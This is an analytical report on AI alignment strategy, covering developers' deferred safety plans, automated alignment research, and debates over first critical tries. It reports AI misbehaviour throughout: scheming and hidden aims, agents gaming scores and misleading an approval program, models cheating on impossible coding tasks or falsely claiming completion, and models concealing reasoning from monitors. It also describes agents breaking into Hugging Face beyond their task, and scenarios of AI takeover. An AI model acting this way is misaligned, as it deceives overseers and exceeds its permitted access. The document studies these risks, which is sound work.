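People can often catch misbehaviour in today's AI systems because they write out what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. A more capable system might do neither. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that developers cannot safely give such a system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what happens. So researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internals, and judge how much it reveals about the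 behaviour that matters.

### What developers put off, and until when

Three leading developers have each published plans that leave part of this problem for later.

| Developer and date | What it left for later | When it expected an answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | The core technical problem of aligning superintelligence | Within four years |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Safeguards for models several generations ahead | Before its models needed them |
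| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Oversight of AI whose work people cannot check unaided | No date |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A safe way to let AI improve itself | No date, but an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

OpenAI gave its 2023 goal, due by July 2027, to a new Superalignment team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use it to align more powerful systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the team never got the promised computing power. Using AI to do alignment research, the team's central idea, is now a leading proposal in the field.

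Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company defined the first levels in detail but left most of the detail of the higher ones for later, because it could not yet tell what models that advanced would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Few of the earlier projects had a comparable commitment to stop if a solution was not ready in time.

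*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) noted in September 2025 that Anthropic had not specified which capabilities would put a model in the fourth level, though the company expected to reach that level within two years. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the higher levels were still largely undefined. The new version sets nonbinding public safety goals and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the pledge to pause was gone. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

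Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies produced results only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and it thought a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

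That was more candid than quietly weakening the levels. But Anthropic removed the brake before reaching the models the brake was designed for, much as the NRC replaced its dates for a waste repository with "when necessary".

In the technical paper describing its approach, Google DeepMind assumes that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, which would let researchers learn from each system before the next arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the approach also relies on future AI to improve human oversight, or even to make it unnecessary.

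OpenAI now has a date for building an automated researcher but not for solving alignment. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes the automated researcher will work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable, but says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace and does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

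### A wait before each model helps build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks, including alignment, can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, to help build the next.

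Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later.

Such a wait delays development by less than its full length, because people and older models can keep working on the successor. Suppose a new model would make that work 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the team would do work that takes just over nine days with the new model, so it would lose less than five days. In a 90-day wait, it would lose 30. The main benefit is probably the chance to test a model before it influences its successor, but 14 days is a short time for such tests, since Anthropic's own laboratory studies had taken longer than the gap between models.

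Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a larger concession than the 14 days. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

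Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that careful developers can do this but doesn't argue for it. The objection is fair, because careful testing and good security help against known dangers but provide no way to recognise a misaligned system that passes the tests.

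### How automated alignment research would work

Bowkis and colleagues draw on several earlier proposals to explain how AI could help with that problem. They call a system that pursues a hidden aim a "schemer", and they describe development as a series of increasingly capable agents.

1. Researchers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that it is not scheming.
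2. People and many copies of Agent 0 look for ways to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether it is scheming.
3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to align and assess Agent 2.

The cycle repeats, and agents take over more of the research each time. At first, people choose the goals and judge what the experiments mean. Later, agents invent the methods and measurements and write much of the safety assessment, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, Agent N can always do the research needed to align Agent N+1.

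Small risks can add up over many generations. If each generation's assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a schemer, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. One mistake could also lead to others, because the schemer would then help assess its successor.

### How the research could mislead without sabotage

A scheming AI might sabotage the research, or people and AI agents might fail to find a way to align the next system. In the second case, developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third danger, that honest agents produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

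Alignment research requires judgements that are harder to check than a mathematical proof or a piece of code, where experts agree on what counts as correct. For example, experts may share a mistaken view about whether an honesty test reveals how a much more capable system will behave. If people train agents by rewarding answers they approve of, the agents will learn to repeat the mistakes people cannot see.

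Human researchers make such mistakes too, but mistakes in research done by AI agents may be harder to catch. Training agents for reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested. Agents may also produce too much research for people to review carefully, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments.

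Even sound research can lead to a false conclusion if researchers combine it badly. Suppose they begin with even odds that an agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how agents behave, they may count for little more than one paper. The odds would then be about 3 to 1, which leaves roughly a 25% chance of scheming. Papers written by copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training and data.

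Scientists in other fields correct mistakes like these over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiment and theory forced them to give up the idea. Their mistake caused no catastrophe in the meantime. An overly optimistic alignment researcher could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

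Researchers have two main ideas for training agents to make better judgements. The first is to train an agent on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but researchers cannot check whether it has without a reliable way to judge the harder tasks. The second is to split a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two agents debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements, and no existing method is good at combining answers whose errors may be related.

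Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often such errors would occur, and people with access to good independent tests might catch most of them. But their argument does refute the idea that ruling out sabotage would make automated alignment research safe.

### What automated researchers achieved in August 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated researchers on problems that are easier to judge. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open model to behave better. Much of the work took place at Anthropic.

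The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could keep trying methods for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five standard tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

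Each method was scored on the share of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on each test, combined across tests as a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped agents from winning by improving on only some of the tests.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

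Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

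Another experiment came closer to the plan in which each generation helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the tests on unseen problems are.

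Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) because the agents were confirmed to have cheated. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some had copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and it may miss tricks that it would consider reasonable. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

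These experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce an alignment failure once people can measure it. The F-1's engineers similarly cured combustion instability without a full theory, because they could time how long each engine took to settle. The experiments are much weaker evidence about failures nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' warning, and acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or rare failures have no tests yet, and some may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow.

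### Does misalignment stop a release?

For alignment, the least settled of this report's four questions about each bet is whether the problem is blocking. If misaligned AI were useless, developers would have to solve alignment before they could sell anything.

Recent reports suggest that misalignment can block a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic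 recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but gives no reason.

But developers have released models they knew would misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues quote figures from the companies' own safety documents. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of cases. These evaluations were designed to tempt the models, and people can still catch most errors of this kind, so releasing the models may have been reasonable. The releases do show that a model can be misaligned in some respects and still be worth selling.

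Both sets of evidence fit the explanation that misalignment blocks a release only when people can see it and think it dangerous enough. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If models get better at this, misalignment will be less likely to block a release, even though the danger will have grown.

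Blocking a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally. According to Mills, people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Those models could still help build their successors, the step Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that restricting one model may do little to slow a company. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release while it improved security and monitoring. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra, because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking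 abilities. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but the amount used for other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction, so by these figures the total fell by only about 2%.

Misalignment is therefore a partly blocking problem. It can delay a product, but so far it has not stopped developers from building more capable systems.

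### Recovery, fallbacks and the missing science

OpenAI could recover from the July break-in because people noticed it and were still able to change the systems. With a far more capable AI, people might not be able to do either. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

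Developers have a partial fallback because they can keep selling their existing models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would stop if they could not proceed safely. But each would decide for itself when to stop, under pressure from investors and rivals, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one formal promise to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run AI project set the conditions for a pause in advance and give an expert board the legal power to enforce them. No comparable outside body controls the companies' decisions.

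In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide fallback that somebody would still have to build. The United States and China would lead a ban on the largest training runs, with inspectors tracking AI chips and checking how people use them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think their agreement could work technically. But they concede that the political will for it does not exist, and that it could become harder to enforce the longer governments wait, as algorithms improve.

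The underlying science is also missing. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes Anthropic's statement that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, from any cause.

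If we took that as the chance of failure, the chance of success would be 75–90%. In the break-even table, those odds are enough when the gain from starting early and the further harm from failure are both 100, but not when the harm is 1,000. Without the science, a developer could be well below the break-even point and not know it.

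## Whether the historical record applies to AI

Past projects could help developers estimate those odds, but only if AI resembles them in the ways that determined their outcomes. In every case so far, failure left people alive who could usually try again. NASA rebuilt its capsule after the Apollo 1 fire, and Livermore kept firing its laser for ten years after missing its deadline. Some researchers argue that the most important failure in AI would leave nobody able to try again.

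### What makes a try critical

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties it to the moment when AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people can no longer count on a takeover attempt failing, so their safety depends on the AI not wanting to try. Developers may not know when they have reached this point, and each more powerful system that follows is another critical try.

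The worry about AI depends on more than having only one try at avoiding an irreversible outcome. It also depends on the premise that practice on safe systems is a poor guide to dangerous ones. Having only one try is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one chance to avoid a deadly poison, but hardly any bottles contain one. Irreversibility is not unique to AI either, since extinction by asteroid would be just as permanent. With enough warning, though, engineers could practise on other asteroids, or send a second mission if the first one missed.

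Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may require other superintelligent AIs, which might join the attacker. The plan therefore depends on keeping AI systems from coordinating, a problem researchers can already study in weaker agents. One discouraging early sign comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face, where an agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*).

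### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the fullest case that AI allows only one try. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), he argues that earlier experience and ways of making repairs reduce the danger of having only one try without removing it. He compares them to wings, which hold an aircraft up but do not make it weightless.

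His first example is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Nobody could go there to fix it, so its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, its battery was wearing out, so they sent an update to stop it from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive commands, including any that would have undone the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

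Viking 1 is good evidence that a repair can destroy the means of making further repairs. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the lander had already worked for years. In AI, the means of making further repairs is people's ability to retrain a model or shut it down. Realistic tests of how often AI agents weaken that ability would be better evidence than the record of any space probe.

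The second example is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past valves during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the spacecraft prepared its engine. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

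Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they understand their models far less well than NASA understood gases and valves. He also thinks the step from safe AI to AI that could kill everyone is larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. His argument depends mainly on this second claim, which he treats as too obvious to need much defence. He accepts that Mars Observer was a single try only for the people who had staked their work on it, since NASA could learn from the loss and send other spacecraft.

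The Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929, is a case in which the loser could not start again. Its forts protected much of the French border, but planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it, which would give France time to move troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, under air cover, and France fell.

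Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries because they will build many systems. French soldiers fought many battles and could lose one without losing the war, but France had only one chance to get its overall defence right. Similarly, a new company can redesign a shoe many times, but it cannot try again after it goes out of business.

A commenter on the post objects that Yudkowsky misunderstands the Maginot Line. On this account, France built it to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. The attack did go through Belgium, but the army lost the battle there. This changes the explanation of the defeat, though France still had no second chance. Another reply, that Germany also had only one try and won, weakens the analogy more. Having only one try makes failure final, but the chance of failure depends on how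 hard the problem is and how well people have prepared for it.

### Three lessons from Chernobyl

Yudkowsky also cites the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded during a safety test in 1986. Its designers had a written theory of why it should not explode, its operators had handbooks, and reactors of this type had run for years. He concludes that even serious engineers can produce something that almost works, and that AI companies are less serious than the Soviet engineers were.

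One reply is that people had calculated the flaw in advance. When operators lowered the control rods to shut the reactor down, the rods' graphite ends first pushed aside water that had been absorbing neutrons, so the power could rise. The danger was greatest when few rods were already in the core. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had independently worked out in classified reports how such a reactor could explode. Officials thought the fix was too expensive for such a small risk and told operators to keep enough rods in the core. But a computer in another building had to calculate the figure operators needed, and the control room did not display it.

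The commenter gives no source for the classified reports, but engineers did measure the power rise from the rods at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania in 1983. If the rest is also true, Chernobyl is more like the foam strike on *Columbia* than the loss of Mars Observer. The French also had a warning from war games, which had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes. In these cases, giving people who had found a danger the power to stop the work would have helped more than greater humility about unknown dangers.

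This hardly makes Yudkowsky's conclusion more comfortable, because a known flaw that managers ignore is just as fatal as an unknown one. But it means the most relevant evidence about AI companies is whether they stop when their own tests go badly.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, draw a third lesson from the same accident. They think Chernobyl taught engineers not to rely on safety devices added to an inherently unsafe design, and they want developers to build values into a model from the start of training. They assume that values learned early are harder to remove. Chernobyl is not evidence of whether this is true, but researchers could test it by training two otherwise similar models, one with values built in from the start and one with values added later, and trying to corrupt both.

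### How much weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky made an earlier version of his argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that he did not think alignment was impossible for human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try but expected people to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of often treating the first point as if it ruled out the second. Carlsmith also expects people to learn from failures that do not end in extinction, such as catching an AI in a failed attempt to take over.

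In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky denies that he ever wanted people to rely on pure theory. He thinks people will learn from weaker systems, but not enough. Several researchers commented that this leaves only a disagreement about degree. One wrote that every level of AI capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower the risk substantially. The effect would depend on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

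The commenters are right that analogies cannot settle this. Experience sometimes transfers, as it did for Apollo, and sometimes doesn't, as with Mars Observer, but neither case shows which AI will resemble.

Yudkowsky has a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they know which sum is worth stealing. An AI may also be able to tell whether it is in a test or has a real chance to take over. A rocket engine cannot tell the difference, so testing the F-1 was much simpler than testing a capable AI.

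Some evidence supports this premise. Großmann cites one study in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew about it. In another, models trained on texts describing safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, so the tests may have made them look safer than they were. But researchers learned this from models too weak to take over, which is the kind of learning Christiano expects.

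Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that a series of slightly stronger AIs gives useful warnings only if the earlier ones show a milder form of the later problem. Similarly, if physicists fear that a large bomb will ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth as powerful will not reassure them unless they know how the danger changes with size.

Researchers could partly measure how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. Before training each new model, they could write down how they expect it to behave and which existing fixes will still work, then check. The automated researchers' methods still worked on larger models, which slightly supports Christiano's view, but that work dealt with known failures in small models. Even a long run of correct predictions would leave some doubt about behaviour that appears only when an AI could win a conflict with humans.

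### Could people find the right theory without retries?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a stronger position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose chapter *A Cursed Problem* covers what earlier engineering projects can teach. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the book's website, they argue that even three hundred years of theory would probably lead people to the wrong answer if nobody could try making an AI radically smarter and see what happened. They give the example of astronomy, where scholars long agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter.

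Galileo's example partly undercuts the argument, because he corrected the mistake with a better instrument, from a safe distance, without a disaster happening first. If researchers could see a model's aims by examining its internals, they might correct a false theory of alignment before relying on it. The argument therefore depends on whether the decisive evidence can come only from a dangerous system. Researchers could test their instruments by hiding aims in models and asking other teams to find them, although success on today's models would not guarantee success on much stronger ones.

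Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, puts much of his remaining hope in such tools because they could catch a critical failure early enough for it to be treated as an ordinary one. Someone replied that a company might see the warning and carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would catch up.

Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He guesses that a single try might have a two-thirds chance of going well if optimism were the only other problem. At those odds, the chance that two independent tries both go well would be about 44%. He guesses that the overall chance of failure on current plans is 80 or 90%, mainly because companies are racing and do not understand their systems.

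Kokotajlo suggests two ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests could make a critical try less like a first try, and layers of monitoring could keep a failure from becoming catastrophic. Both approaches worked for Apollo, whose astronauts practised rendezvous in Earth orbit, where they could still get home if a rendezvous failed.

### Does humanity have a good record?

A more hopeful argument is that people have solved most of the technical problems they have taken seriously. Carlsmith makes a narrower claim, that people sometimes get something complicated right the first time, citing the Moon landing. He attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes situations that were similar enough to the real one. His example therefore supports optimism about AI only if researchers can find such situations for alignment, and he leaves open whether they can.

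First attempts at new technology do not have an especially good record, even when the science is well known. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's post, says that about half of the CubeSats (small satellites) launched up to around 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The share later fell to about 20%. He mainly credits companies that launched many copies of one design and teams that bought parts which had already flown, so the improvement came from having more tries.

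Experts can also make large mistakes after years of success. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 test of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The bomb worked, so anyone counting only solved technical problems would list it as a success.

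The most useful record for AI would cover first attempts where failure could not be corrected. That record would be short, and it could not include human extinction because nobody would survive to document it. The seven cases in this report add little to it. The uranium bomb, for example, worked on its first use, but its designers understood the physics well and could have built another if it had failed.

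### Objections to the comparison itself

Other critics think it is a mistake to compare alignment with a big engineering project at all. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to treating alignment as a mainly technical problem that is clearly defined, can realistically be solved, and is either solved or not. They argue that this view may lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. That is a psychological claim that experiments could test, for instance by describing alignment in different ways to different groups of officials and asking how fast each would proceed.

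Martin and Halina made a related case in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019). The Manhattan Project began with about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics behind it, and everyone could see that the Trinity test had succeeded. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and no agreed test for success. Martin and Halina exaggerate a little when they say the wartime project needed very little new physics, since xenon poisoning and the neutrons from plutonium-240 surprised its engineers. Their point that no AI project had comparable funding is out of date. But they are right about the test for success, and the difference is even greater for alignment, because a system that only appears aligned could pass an alignment test.

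They do see one similarity, which is that the people who solve a technical problem may have little say over what happens next. In the Franck Report, nuclear scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government used it anyway.

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. He first objects that human values conflict and change, and that AI may itself change them, so developers have no fixed target. This objection is weaker against the narrower goal of making an AI pursue its developers' intentions, although those can be vague too.

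Großmann's second claim is that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation. For some kinds of AI system, mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide whether the system will behave as required on every possible input. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Engineers have also managed without such guarantees, including with the F-1 engine. But he argues that rare failures add up. An AI that fails once in a million tasks would fail a thousand times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure could do, which the proofs do not address.

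His third claim is that well-behaved systems can still cause harm together. He cites a study of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Organisations of these agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. As he admits, none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they support the claim only weakly. Better evidence would come from agents that had each passed demanding tests alone before working together.

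If Großmann is right that AI safety is a continuing task, p in the break-even formula needs to be the chance of avoiding catastrophe year after year, rather than the chance that somebody finds a solution by a certain date. With a 99% chance each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years is about 60%. The closest comparison would then be keeping reactors safe for as long as they run.

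### A problem that could help to solve itself

Unlike the technologies in the earlier cases, AI may speed up the research that makes it safe, which favours the optimists. The X-10 reactor produced the plutonium that revealed the flaw in the gun design, but Segrè had to find that flaw, whereas an AI could look for such flaws itself. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, says automated alignment research is central to his picture of how people might solve the alignment problem.

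Speeding up alignment research with AI is not enough by itself, because AI also speeds up capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take 20 more years and building dangerous AI would take five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in six months, but solving alignment still takes two years. For alignment to be solved first, alignment research would have to speed up more than four times as much as capabilities research, or developers would have to slow capabilities research.

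Wagner finds the idea of automating alignment research promising but lists objections that its supporters need to answer. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. An AI may have to be both well aligned and extremely capable before it can do the most important alignment work, in which case people would have to solve alignment before AI could help them solve it. Useful results may also arrive only after AI has become too powerful to control.

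All three objections depend on the order in which AI acquires its abilities, and the older projects provide almost no evidence about that order. Developers could gather direct evidence by measuring how much AI speeds up each kind of research and publishing the two figures separately. They would also need to check whether the alignment results are sound.
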